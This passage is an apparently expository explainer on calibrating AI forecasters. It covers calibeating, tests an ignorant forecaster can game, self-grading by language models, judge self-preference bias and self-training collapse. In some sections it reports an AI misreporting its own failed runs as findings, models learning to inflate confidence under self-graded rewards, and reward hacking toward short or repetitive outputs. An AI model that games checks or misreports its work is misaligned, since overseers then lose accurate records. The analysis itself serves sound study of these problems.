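Platt scaling misses the observed frequencies slightly because no choice of *a* and *b* fits all three. More data won't fix this if the true calibration curve has a shape that Platt scaling can't produce. Isotonic regression assumes only that claims with higher confidence come true at least as often as those with lower confidence, but its results vary more when the record is small, according to *Condition-Stratified Robustness Analysis of Post-Hoc Calibration Methods for Probabilistic Classifiers* (2026).

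*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly 2,000 experiments on tabular data and images, in which correcting forecasts with smooth curves generally worked better than sorting them into bins. The best method still depends on the forecaster. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) compares corrections for five models that predict which telephone customers will leave. Isotonic regression did best on four, and temperature scaling failed on models whose forecasts clustered around two values.

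All these methods assume that future claims at a given level of confidence will come true about as often as past ones did, which the record of past outcomes can't establish.

### Correcting after every outcome

A forecaster who learns each outcome before the next forecast can keep revising the correction, but this doesn't guarantee that she will eventually be calibrated whatever the weather does. An adversary who controls the weather can make it rain exactly when her forecast is below 50%, as the spoiler does in Belot's game. Because he responds to each new forecast, he can keep doing this however often she changes her numbers.

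In his proof about priors, Oakes used a less extreme adversary, who leaves rain to chance but makes its probability depend on the forecast and always differ from it. Real weather doesn't respond to forecasts, but a method that succeeds against this adversary will succeed on any sequence of outcomes.

Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that the forecaster can be calibrated in the long run if she chooses her forecasts partly at random. The adversary may know her method and her whole record, but he has to choose the weather before he sees her forecast. If she might say either 49% or 51%, he can't be sure of making it rain only when she says less than 50%.

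*Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2021) gives a simple way to do this. Suppose a forecaster uses only multiples of 10%. It has rained on 24 of the 40 days when she said 50%, four more than her forecasts implied, and on 24 of the 50 days when she said 60%, six fewer than implied. She now says 50% with probability 0.6 and 60% with probability 0.4, so she is more likely to choose the level with the smaller gap.

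If it rains, saying 60% shrinks the gap at 60% from 6 to 5.6, while saying 50% widens the gap at 50% from 4 to 4.5. If it stays dry, saying 60% widens the first gap to 6.6, while saying 50% shrinks the second to 3.5. In either case, the sum of the squared gaps rises by less than 0.8 on average over her random choice. If she had been certain to say 60%, the adversary could have raised the sum by 7.56 by keeping the day dry.

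If some level has no gap, she uses that one. Otherwise, she can always find two neighbouring levels with gaps in opposite directions. With a small refinement, the procedure guarantees that her average calibration error will eventually be no more than about half the distance between neighbouring levels, which is five percentage points here.

The forecaster uses no weather observations, such as clouds or barometer readings. Foster and Hart call the procedure "backcasting" because it balances the past record instead of predicting the weather. They suggest that good calibration among well-known forecasters is therefore less surprising than it seems, though they don't claim that these forecasters use the procedure.

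Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, explain why a forecaster doesn't need knowledge to be well calibrated. Suppose the adversary had to announce the probability of rain he would use after every possible history. The forecaster could then be well calibrated by repeating his probabilities, rounded to the nearest level she uses. The minimax theorem of game theory implies that, when both players can randomize, she can do equally well without the announcement. So some randomized forecasting method must work against every adversary.

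### Tests that an ignorant forecaster can pass

A client could respond by testing calibration on selected days as well as overall. Suppose the weather alternates between two wet days and two dry days. A constant forecast of 50% passes a check on odd days and another on even days, but fails a check on days that follow two dry ones, because those are always wet. However, Foster and Vohra report a theorem by Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra that a single randomized procedure can eventually pass every such check that a computer could carry out.

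Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, illustrate the problem with a test that compares the average forecast with the overall frequency of rain. A forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can forecast 100% whenever her average so far is below the frequency of rain, 0% whenever it is above, and 50% when the two are equal. She will pass if the test runs long enough.

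More sophisticated tests have the same weakness. *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts* (Sandroni, 2003) considers tests that use only the forecasts and outcomes, reach a verdict after a finite time and rarely reject someone who states the true probabilities. For every such test, an ignorant forecaster who knows the test's rules can pass with the same guaranteed probability as someone who states the true probabilities, whatever the outcomes. Olszewski and Sandroni extended this to tests that have no deadline for rejecting a forecaster but can't use her predictions about later periods. *Many inspections are manipulable* (Shmaya, 2008) extends the result to essentially every test of day-by-day forecasts that anyone could define explicitly.

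Instead of only daily forecasts, a client can require a complete theory in advance, with a forecast for every possible history, including those that never occur. Dekel and Feinberg showed that a test of this kind can catch ignorant forecasters, and Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, constructed one that rarely rejects a true theory. A client with a frozen copy of an AI forecaster could ask it about hypothetical histories, but exposing an ignorant forecaster this way may take an extremely long time.

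Limits on computing power can also make a test harder for an ignorant forecaster to pass. Fortnow and Vohra devised a fast test in which the outcomes encode a number and its factors, so such a forecaster would need to be good at factoring large numbers. Another approach is to compare forecasters. Foster and Vohra describe a test by Al-Najjar and Weinstein that can identify the better informed of two experts if one of them knows the true probabilities, but both may pass if neither does.

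These theorems concern forecasters who set out to pass a known test, so they are no reason to think an honest analyst's good calibration is accidental. They do give clients another reason to compare forecasters by Brier score instead of calibration alone.

### Calibeating

An analyst could use the random procedure to guarantee its own calibration, but it would have to ignore its research. Foster and Hart asked in *Calibeating* whether a forecaster can gain calibration without losing expertise. Their answer is to replace each forecast with the frequency of the event on earlier occasions when that forecast was made. A forecast that appears for the first time can be replaced with any value. The rule works like a conversion table that changes after every outcome and uses only past information.

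Suppose the original forecasts take *m* different values. For yes-or-no events, the theorem says that after *t* forecasts

0 ≤ *B*(corrected) − *R*(original) ≤ *m*(ln *t* + 1)/*t*

The right-hand side shrinks towards zero as the record grows. Since the original Brier score is K + R, the corrected forecasts have a score lower by at least K, apart from this shrinking error. "Calibeating" means beating a forecaster by her own calibration score. The theorem holds for every sequence of outcomes, even one chosen by an adversary, and the correction needs no randomness.

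The proof compares the running frequency, which the correction uses, with the final frequency, which defines R. Let *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ be the outcomes at one level of confidence, and let *f*ᵢ be the frequency of successes among the first *i*. Then

Σ(*y*ᵢ − *f*ₙ)² = Σ(1 − 1/*i*)(*y*ᵢ − *f*ᵢ₋₁)²

To see why, we can shift the scale so that the average of the first *n* − 1 outcomes is zero. If the *n*th outcome is *x* on this scale, the new average is *x*/*n*, and the sum of squared distances from the average grows by *x*² − *n*(*x*/*n*)² = (1 − 1/*n*)*x*².

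The left side is this level's contribution to R, before dividing by *t*. The corrected forecasts have a total penalty of Σ(*y*ᵢ − *f*ᵢ₋₁)², which exceeds the left side by Σ(1/*i*)(*y*ᵢ − *f*ᵢ₋₁)². No squared error exceeds 1, so this difference is at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n*, which is at most ln *n* + 1. Adding up the *m* levels and dividing by *t* gives the theorem.

Much of the extra error from learning therefore occurs early. *Calibeating Made Simple* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this extra error must grow logarithmically in the worst case. The paper treats each confidence level as a separate learning problem and compares the correction with the best single number in hindsight.

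### Ten corrected forecasts

Suppose seven of the analyst's first ten "90%" forecasts came true, in the order below. The correction leaves the first forecast at 90% because there is no earlier record.

| Forecast | Earlier successes | Corrected forecast | Came true? | Brier penalty at 90% | Brier penalty after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none yet | 90% | yes | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 1 of 1 | 100% | yes | 0.01 | 0.00 |
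| 3 | 2 of 2 | 100% | no | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2 of 3 | 66.7% | yes | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 3 of 4 | 75% | yes | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| 6 | 4 of 5 | 80% | yes | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 7 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% | no | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| 8 | 5 of 7 | 71.4% | yes | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 9 | 6 of 8 | 75% | yes | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 7 of 9 | 77.8% | no | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| Total | | | | 2.50 | 2.67 |

The correction made the score slightly worse. Its largest error was the third forecast, which was 100% after only two successes. The logarithmic rule would have given that forecast an infinite penalty, so versions of calibeating for that rule keep forecasts away from 0 and 100%. Someone who knew the final frequency could have forecast 70% every time, for a total penalty of 2.10. The correction's total penalty was 0.57 higher, well below the theorem's limit of ln 10 + 1 = 3.30 on that difference.

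The original penalties for all 300 of the "90%" forecasts add up to 63. Forecasting the final frequency of 75% every time would have given 56.25. By the theorem, the corrected total can exceed that by at most 6.70, so it can't be more than 62.95, slightly below the original total, whatever order the 225 successes and 75 failures arrive in. In a random order, the corrected total would typically be much lower, about 57.6.

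The theorem doesn't guarantee that correction will improve the analyst's overall Brier score. With three levels and 1,000 forecasts, it permits an error of 0.024, about three times the 0.00775 that perfect recalibration could gain. The 50% forecasts needed no correction, so adjusting them could only add noise. If the forecasts came in random order, the overall score would still typically improve, from 0.230 to about 0.227. Guaranteeing an improvement would take about 3,550 forecasts with the same frequencies.

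### When the correction needs correcting

Corrected forecasts can have a good Brier score without being calibrated. Suppose the analyst always says 90%, and an adversary makes the event happen only when the corrected forecast is below 50%. The corrected forecasts soon alternate between exactly 50%, when the event never happens, and slightly less than 50%, when it always does. Calibeating's guarantee still holds, since the Brier score falls from about 0.41 to about 0.25, but a client who took the corrected forecasts literally would be badly misled.

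Even without an adversary, running frequencies produce many different numbers. In the ten-step example, six of the eight corrected levels appeared only once, so each of those six had an observed frequency of 0 or 100%. Rounding helps with this problem but not with the adversary. Further corrections could each improve on the one before, but their errors would add up.

Foster and Hart solve this by adding randomness. For each original level, their stochastic version runs a separate balancing procedure like the one for rain. It draws the corrected forecast from a fixed list of numbers, using the outcomes on past occasions when both the original and the corrected forecast were the same. This keeps the information in the analyst's forecasts and makes the new numbers calibrated. If the list has *d* numbers, and every probability is less than *δ* from one of them, then the expected calibration score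 and the expected excess over R are both at most

*δ*² + *md*(ln *t* + 1)/*t*

This stronger guarantee needs far more data. With the analyst's three levels and a list of multiples of 10%, the second term is 0.26 after 1,000 forecasts, more than the 0.25 Brier score of someone who always forecasts 50%. After 100,000 forecasts it is about 0.004. Chen and colleagues have since found a method for yes-or-no events that is calibrated in the long run and keeps the faster calibeating rate.

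The guarantee also depends on the scoring rule. Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, prove that long-run calibration carries over from the Brier score to every bounded proper scoring rule, but calibeating may not. Forecasting the simple running frequency achieves calibeating for all proper rules under which a small change in the forecast makes only a small change in the penalty. A client who acts only above a threshold may not have this guarantee, since her loss can change abruptly when the forecast crosses it.

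### When the world or the forecaster changes

Calibeating limits the total penalty over many forecasts, so it guarantees nothing about the next one. It can also be slow to adjust to a sudden change. Suppose that after the analyst's first 300 "90%" forecasts, only 40% of new ones come true. The corrected figure would still be 66% after 100 new forecasts, and would take 750 to fall to 50%. The theorem would still hold throughout, because its benchmark is the best single number for the whole period, which would also fit the new conditions badly.

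A correction that gives recent cases more weight adapts faster but is noisier. Gupta and Ramdas instead update the two numbers in Platt scaling, *a* and *b*, after each outcome. In one simulation, they trained a model on the first 1,000 of 6,000 cases and let the inputs drift until its predictions were the opposite of the truth. The updated correction then reversed them. Earlier in the drift, when no choice of *a* and *b* could help much, the corrected predictions were less confident, between 20% and 40%. But the drift was gradual, and every outcome was available immediately. If an analyst's forecasts take a year to settle, the correction will always be at least a year behind.

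The outcomes must also be recorded accurately. If the analyst marks every forecast as a success, its running frequencies will rise towards 100%, and the theorem will hold only for that false record. The theorem also does not cover a model that adjusts its confidence without using outcomes.

Replacing the forecaster can make an old correction harmful. Foster and Hart describe a large online retailer whose purchasing team had learned to buy more than an old, uncalibrated model suggested. When the retailer switched to a more accurate and calibrated neural network, it lost money until the team stopped making that adjustment.

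## Can a system vouch for itself by its own judgement?

A correction based on outcomes is only as accurate as the record of those outcomes. Checking whether 1,000 forecasts came true takes time, so a client might let the AI analyst check its own. The record would then depend on the same judgement it is meant to test.

### Roxanne's fuel gauge

In 2000 the philosopher Jonathan Vogel described a driver, Roxanne, who has never checked whether her fuel gauge works. One day it reads "full", so she believes the tank is full, and she notes that the reading matches the contents. She does this on many days with different readings, finds a match every time, and concludes that the gauge is reliable. Philosophers call this bootstrapping, and most think something is wrong with it.

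Vogel was arguing against reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Roxanne's gauge and her eyes are in fact reliable, so a reliabilist seems committed to saying that each of her steps is justified, including the last.

An old idea in the theory of knowledge is that an investigation can't support a conclusion it could never have counted against. Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, uses this idea to explain Roxanne's mistake. She could have known before she started that she would find a match every day. He calls an inquiry a no-lose investigation if it meets three conditions.

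1. Beforehand, the investigator has no justification for believing the claim.
2. She knows that she won't end up with justification for believing that it is false.
3. She knows that if the claim is true, she will end up with justification for believing it.

In Titelbaum's example, a king has heard an unreliable rumour that a visiting jester is a ladies' man. He orders the jester to describe his conquests truthfully if the rumour is true, and to invent convincing ones if it isn't. The king will hear stories of seduction either way, so it would be absurd if they gave him better grounds for believing the rumour, even if they were all true. A client who lets an analyst grade itself, knowing that it will pass everything, is in the same position.

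### Which step goes wrong?

The philosophers Kung and Yamada think Roxanne goes wrong in her last step, where she generalises from past matches to the gauge's reliability. Her method would have recorded a match however much fuel was in the tank, so her matches are a worthless sample. On this view, she may be justified in believing each reading but not in trusting the gauge in general.

In Titelbaum's version of the story, Roxanne doesn't need to generalise. She knows that the gauge is either always right or always wrong, so a single match is enough to show that it is always right. Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, adds that a gauge that picked one of five readings at random would be right ten days running only about once in ten million tries. If Roxanne is entitled to believe that all ten readings were right, she can hardly stay undecided about whether the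 gauge works. Her reasoning goes wrong before she generalises from a bad sample, when she counts each reading as correct.

According to Barnett, Roxanne's confidence in each reading should match the gauge's expected reliability if no answer was more likely beforehand. Guess calibration treats a person's own conclusions in much the same way. Suppose a gauge has two possible readings and is equally likely to be perfect or to be right half of the time. Its expected reliability is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 75%. If Roxanne is 75% confident in each reading, she can use the gauge for years and remain 50% sure that it is perfect, as she should. Being 95% confident in each reading would commit her to being 90% sure that the gauge is perfect, though she has learned nothing about it.

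Some circularity may be unavoidable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* describes William Alston's example of someone who tests sense perception by sampling perceptual beliefs and counting how many are true. She has to use her senses to do the counting. Titelbaum also mentions James Van Cleve's argument that any theory strict enough to rule out bootstrapping leads to scepticism. Externalists, who hold that justification can depend on facts a person has no access to, can reply that circular support is genuine when the source is in fact reliable. Bondy rejects such defences in *Epistemic Circularity and Transmission Failure* because he thinks the premises of a circular argument can't pass their justification on to its conclusion.

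The externalist defence is of little use to a client, even if it is correct. It implies that self-grading supports the analyst if the analyst is reliable, but she is trying to find out whether the analyst is reliable.

*Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?* distinguishes believing a witness because he says he is reliable from critically examining a large body of his testimony. Such an examination can be a reasonable way to judge him, because a long account gives a bad witness many chances to contradict himself and so reveal that he is unreliable.

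### Asking the system whether it is reliable

A client could also ask the analyst whether it is reliable instead of checking the record. Barnett calls this self-verification. The answer can carry a little information, because the analyst might have said no.

He imagines Carol, who visits an island where everyone is either a knight, who always answers correctly, or a fool, who answers at random. She thinks islanders A and B are each equally likely to be a knight or a fool. If A says that B is a knight, Carol should be 75% confident that B is one. If A says that he himself is a knight, she should be only 67% confident, because all knights say this about themselves and so do half of the fools. A fool can wrongly call someone else a knight or a fool, but the only mistake he can make about himself is to claim to be a knight.

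Barnett's fools in effect toss a coin, but an unreliable language model might say yes far more than half the time. If fools said yes 90% of the time, hearing A claim to be a knight would raise Carol's confidence that he is one from 50% to only 53%. The claim helps even less if A might also be someone who is always wrong, since such a person would claim to be a knight too. If all three types are equally likely, the claim leaves A's expected reliability unchanged at 50%.

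### When the analyst grades itself

Most real graders catch some of their own failures. Suppose the analyst marks as correct 98% of its forecasts that came true and 60% of those that didn't. If 225 of its 300 forecasts at 90% confidence came true, it marks about 220.5 of those as correct, along with 45 of the 75 that failed. Its recorded success rate is then 265.5/300, or 88.5%, while its true rate is 75%. The recorded gap between confidence and success is 1.5 percentage points instead of 15. This is less than one standard error for 300 forecasts, so a client who tested for overconfidence would find none.

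The lower levels come out even further from the truth. If a share *f* of the forecasts at some level came true, the record shows

0.98*f* + 0.60(1 − *f*) = 0.60 + 0.38*f*

so a level where every forecast failed would still show a success rate of about 60%.

| Stated confidence | Really came true | Passed by the analyst |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 75% | 88.5% |
| 70% | 65% | 84.7% |
| 50% | 50% | 79.0% |

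The analyst looks underconfident on this record. Recalibrating from it would raise the 70% forecasts to about 85% and the 50% forecasts to 79%, and would barely lower the 90% forecasts. The analyst's Brier score would improve from 0.166 to 0.132 when computed from its own grades, but would worsen from 0.230 to 0.268 when computed from what happened. Forecasting 50% every time would have scored better, at 0.25.

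A proper scoring rule would reward the analyst for predicting the grade instead of the event, as in the case of the clerk who marked some failures as successes. The analyst would do best to say 88.5% for a claim it knew was 75% likely, and 60% for a claim it knew was false. A developer who used these scores as training rewards would teach the model to misreport its confidence in this way.

The error rates in this example are invented, but real judges can be worse. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested language models as judges of feedback on 366 incorrect programs written by high-school students. The judges recognised more than 96% of the valid outputs but less than 25% of the invalid ones. If a system was right 75% of the time, a judge with rates of exactly 96% and 25% would pass about 91% of its work. Judging feedback on a program is probably harder than checking who won an election, so an analyst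 might do better on forecasts with clear public outcomes.

Self-grading is still useful if the client treats the grades as evidence about outcomes, not as outcomes. With the analyst's error rates, a pass is only 1.6 times as likely for a true forecast as for a false one, but a fail is 20 times as likely for a false forecast as for a true one. A fail is therefore much more informative than a pass. The chance that an event the analyst forecast at 90% happened rises from 75% to 83% if the analyst passes the forecast, and drops to 13% if it fails it. The client needs both error rates to calculate this, though, and she can't get them from the analyst's grades.

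### Do models favour their own work?

A model may rate its own answers highly because it is biased or because the answers are good. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) points out that comparing a judge's scores for itself with its scores for others doesn't separate these two causes, and it instead subtracts an independent judgement of each answer's quality.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, dealt with the problem by matching answers for quality. They had 20 models respond to 100 requests, such as how to clean a showerhead. Two further models, versions of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, scored the answers out of ten, and the researchers kept pairs whose scores differed by at most 0.25. Each of the 20 models then chose between its own answer and a matched one twice, with the order reversed the second time. The researchers measured how often a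 model picked its own answer both times, then subtracted how often it consistently picked a designated answer when both came from other models.

Eight models favoured their own work, nine favoured other models' work, and three showed no significant bias. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74% of pairs, against a baseline of 43%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19%, against a baseline of 42%. More capable models were not reliably fairer. The matching was imperfect, since human experts agreed with it on 79.8% of a set of deliberately close cases, so some of the apparent bias may reflect real differences in quality.

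*UDA* (2025) found a similar spread. On one set of prompts, models' ratings of their own answers ranged from 38% below to 90% above those of other judges. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested models that work with images as well as text and found a more uniform bias, with all of them favouring themselves.

Part of the effect seems to come from knowing whose work it is. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a task with no correct answer, so that writing style and quality couldn't be confused with favouritism. When the judges didn't know who had made a selection, self-preference disappeared. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score and labelling it as someone else's lowered it, whoever had really made it. An analyst that settles forecasts from its own log knows that they are its own,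 but a client can easily remove the author and the stated confidence from the log before grading.

All these studies involve judging which piece of work is better. Judging whether an event happened depends less on taste, so the bias may be smaller when a model decides whether forecasts came true.

### Can a model catch its own mistakes?

An unbiased model may still be unable to recognize its own errors. The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its staff's jobs, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a failure from an earlier round, when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models. It set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer, and then reported these failures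 as a key finding about what the models could do. This is a single case, but it shows how the misunderstanding that causes an error can also hide it. The chatbots in Cash's sketching test similarly judged that they had done well after doing badly.

A second look improves a model's accuracy only if it corrects more answers than it spoils. For example, a model might get 750 of 1,000 questions right. On review, it changes 100 wrong answers, correcting 50 of them, and replaces 15 right answers with wrong ones. Its accuracy rises from 75% to 78.5%. If it had replaced 75 right answers instead of 15, its accuracy would have fallen to 72.5%. The model's own judgement can't show which of these has happened, and a client needs some known answers to find out.

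Contradictions are easier to find because finding them doesn't require knowing the right answer. Suppose the analyst gives a company a 70% chance of winning a contract and, when asked separately, a 45% chance of not winning it. The two figures add up to 115%, so at least one must be wrong. The analyst can correct this by itself. Lowering each figure by 7.5 points, to 62.5% and 37.5%, reduces the combined Brier penalty whether or not the company wins, though only by 0.011.

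Rewording a question works in much the same way. If the analyst says 80% to one wording and 60% to another with the same meaning, at least one answer is off by 10 points or more. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) applied a version of this test to models that choose the better of two answers. One of the stronger judges, MiniMax-M2.7, changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places. Assuming one answer in each pair was better, one of the two verdicts in each of those cases was wrong, so its error rate over both orders was at least 7%. We can calculate this minimum without knowing which answers were better.

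Such consistency checks can show that a system's error is at least a certain size, but they can't show that it is small. An analyst that gives a claim 90% under every wording, and its opposite 10%, passes them all, even if only 75% of its "90%" forecasts come true. Kadane's forecaster, who was sure that it would rain on every odd-numbered day, was also perfectly coherent. Getting the same answer from the same model ten times shows that the answer is stable, but it may still be a misconception.

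### Does a second judge help?

A client who doesn't trust the analyst's grades could have a second model grade the forecasts too, and count a forecast as a success only if both models pass it. How much this helps depends on whether the two models make the same mistakes. In the table below, the second model has the same error rates as the analyst, and the correlation measures how much their grading errors overlap, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical).

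| Correlation of errors | False forecasts that both pass | Recorded success rate at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 81.0% |
| 0.7 | 53% | 86.3% |
| 0.95 | 59% | 88.1% |
| 1 | 60% | 88.5% |

The true rate is 75%. An independent judge removes more than half of the distortion, while a judge whose errors correlate at 0.95 with the analyst's removes almost none.

High correlations are common in practice. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* estimated correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 within juries made up only of Qwen3 models, and 0.66 to 0.71 within juries of MiniMax models. By a standard formula, *n* votes with correlation *ρ* are worth *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent votes. Nine votes are therefore worth about 1.05 independent votes at a correlation of 0.95, and about 1.4 at 0.7.

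A judge from another company may still make the same mistakes as the system it judges. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites a study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 models, in which the larger and more accurate ones made highly correlated errors, even across providers. It also cites a finding by Goel and colleagues that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Related models may also prefer each other's work. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, nine of the 12 pairings between different Qwen-based models showed this preference. However, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* also cites work by Verga and colleagues in which juries of smaller models from different companies reduced bias.

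Disagreement between judges is still useful because, like a contradiction within one model, it shows that at least one of them is wrong. *Beyond Consensus* let a minority of judges veto an output, which worked better than majority voting. But no vote can catch an error that every judge misses. A second judge is most useful when it has information that the analyst lacked, such as the court's published ruling, just as Roxanne would learn more from a dipstick than from a second gauge of the same make.

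The client can also measure a judge's errors on cases where she knows the truth and correct for them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates the two rates in the formula from a sample of answers that people have labelled. With the analyst's rates, the corrected figure is (0.885 − 0.60)/(0.98 − 0.60) = 75%, which matches the true figure. *Beyond Consensus* used a small set of human labels in a related way and reduced its largest estimation error to 1.2%, about half that of the best combination of judges.

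But the correction is sensitive to errors in the estimated rates. If the client settles 100 of the analyst's "90%" forecasts herself, only about 25 of them will be false, so her estimate of the share of false forecasts that the analyst passes has a standard error of about 10 points. If she estimates that share at 70% instead of 60%, she will conclude that the forecasts come true 66% of the time. If she instead used the 100 forecasts to estimate directly how often the forecasts come true, the standard error would be about 4 points.

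## What happens when a model is trained on its own confidence?

A developer could also use the AI analyst's grades of its own work as training rewards. The analyst would answer each question several times, and training would make the answers it was surest of more likely. This is a form of self-training, in which a model learns from its own outputs or from rewards based on its confidence or the agreement among its answers. Self-training takes less human work because nobody has to settle forecasts or supply correct answers. It often improves accuracy for a while, but it also tends to make models more confident than their accuracy justifies.

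### Rewards without answers

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of reward a model can produce without outside help. One kind, certainty rewards, is calculated from the probabilities the model gives to the tokens (words or parts of words) it writes. One version averages the logarithms of these probabilities. Another rewards low entropy, which means the model concentrates its probability on a few possible next tokens.

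Majority voting compares finished answers instead. For example, the model attempts a problem eight times, and each attempt that reaches the most common answer earns a reward of 1, while the others earn 0.

Neither reward depends on the correct answer. Both rely on confident or frequently repeated answers being right more often. That assumption is reasonable on many subjects, but a model can be good at separating right answers from wrong ones (discrimination) on one set of questions and bad at it on another.

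### Three updates towards a wrong answer

Reinforcement learning of this kind balances the reward against a penalty for moving away from the current model. Suppose the majority answer now has probability *p* and will have probability *q* after an update. Its average reward will be *q*, so the best update maximizes

*q* − β[*q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))]

The expression in square brackets is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The slope is zero when

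*q*/(1 − *q*) = *e*^(1/β) × *p*/(1 − *p*)

which gives He and colleagues' formula for the updated probability:

*q* = *pe*^(1/β)/(*pe*^(1/β) + 1 − *p*)

Each full update therefore adds 1/β to the log-odds of the majority answer. Platt scaling also adds a number to the log-odds, but it fits that number to outcomes. The update adds the same amount whether the majority answer is right or wrong.

Suppose a model gives one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, the correct answer 35% and other answers the remaining 25%. If β = 1 and each update reaches its optimum, the probabilities change as follows.

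| Updates | Wrong majority answer | Correct answer | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| 1 | 64% | 21% | 15% |
| 2 | 83% | 10% | 7% |
| 3 | 93% | 4% | 3% |

If the 40% answer had been correct, the same three updates would have raised the model's accuracy on this question from 40% to 93%. This shift of probability towards answers the model already favours is called sharpening.

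He and colleagues prove that, with repeated updates, the majority answer's probability converges to 100%. The proof assumes that the majority answer never changes and that every update covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance to its optimum. The probability left for other answers then shrinks geometrically. If every update reaches its optimum, each one multiplies that remaining probability by a factor that approaches *e*^(−1/β), or about 0.37 for β = 1, and smaller updates shrink it more slowly.

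Real training takes small steps, so He and colleagues checked the assumptions on four mathematics problems, with 1,024 attempts at each step. The majority answer to each problem started with 7% to 15% of the attempts, never lost its lead, and had more than 98% after 50 steps. The first assumption is less likely to hold when there are few attempts. In the example above, the correct answer would get more votes than the wrong one in about 36% of samples of eight, so chance could determine early in training which answer the model learns.

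Sharpening can make a model badly calibrated without changing any of its top answers. Suppose a model gives its top answer a 70% chance on each of 1,000 questions and is right on 700 of them. After enough self-training, it gives the same answers a probability of almost 100%. It is still right on 700, but its ECE rises from 0 to 0.30 and its Brier score worsens from 0.21 to 0.30.

### Early gains, then collapse

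He and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model from Alibaba, using about 17,000 mathematics problems. They trained one copy with majority voting and another with the correct answers, then tested both on three sets of competition problems. At first, the copy trained with majority voting did as well as the other or better. Sharpening should have this effect when the majority is usually right, because the model then gives the right answer more consistently.

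Later the majority-vote reward kept rising while accuracy on the competition problems fell. The researchers varied the training settings for five different self-computed rewards, and nearly every version eventually got worse. When they combined the most stable settings, training still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the problems.

The model's accuracy fell because training on some problems changed its answers to others. The convergence theorem doesn't fully explain this decline because it assumes that every majority answer stays the same. Had that been true, the model would have become more confident in its errors without making new ones.

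The rewards also failed in different ways. One certainty reward multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, which favours short answers. A 100-token solution with 99% confidence in each token scores 0.37, while a ten-token answer with 95% confidence in each scores 0.60. Models trained on this reward began to give very short answers. Rewards based on average entropy led to repetition, since a model can predict repeated text with high confidence. Majority voting deteriorated more slowly, perhaps because it uses only the final answer.

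He and colleagues tested whether self-training corrects errors by training the model on 25 problems, one at a time, with a reward for certainty. On 22 problems, the model's preferred answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model became more confident in it. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. The experiment didn't use majority voting, so it supports sharpening in general but doesn't directly test the theorem.

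Training on a wrong answer sometimes helped the model with other problems. In another experiment, the model trained separately on six problems for which its highest-reward attempts were mostly wrong, and it began to solve two others. But those were the two problems on which its answers had changed from wrong to right when it trained on them directly, so they were unusually favourable test cases.

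Over 600 steps, training remained stable on 32 or 128 problems but collapsed on 512 or more. He et al. repeated the comparison with three random samples, and training always collapsed with 512 problems but never with 32. They think a small set lets a model memorize a few answers without changing its general behaviour. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.057 after training on 32 problems and about twice as large after training on 512.

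He and colleagues trained a model on 32 problems chosen because its majority answers were wrong, and its scores on the competition problems still improved. After 100 steps, the majority answer was wrong on every training problem, and the model's answers to each were moving towards complete agreement. The improvement is encouraging for general accuracy, but anyone who read agreement as confidence would be badly misled on those 32 problems. The experiment measured accuracy, not calibration, so avoiding collapse doesn't show that the model's confidence remained trustworthy.

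He and colleagues also suggest using the time a model takes to collapse to predict how much it would gain from training on correct answers. Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse generally gained more. The paper describes this test as needing no correct answers, but it defines collapse as the point at which less than 1% of the rewards match those the correct answers would give, so detecting collapse still requires knowing the answers.

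### Five rounds of self-training

A model can also learn without any reward, by fine-tuning on its own answers as if a teacher had written them. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque, 2026) measured how this affects confidence. The researchers had Qwen3-1.7B answer 3,000 general-knowledge questions, fine-tuned it on its own answers for two passes, and then had the new model answer the same questions. They did this for five rounds and ran the whole experiment three times with different random seeds.

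After each round, the model answered 600 separate multiple-choice questions. Its accuracy barely changed, from 0.573 to 0.567. Its AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, fell from 0.711 to 0.704, a difference within the noise.

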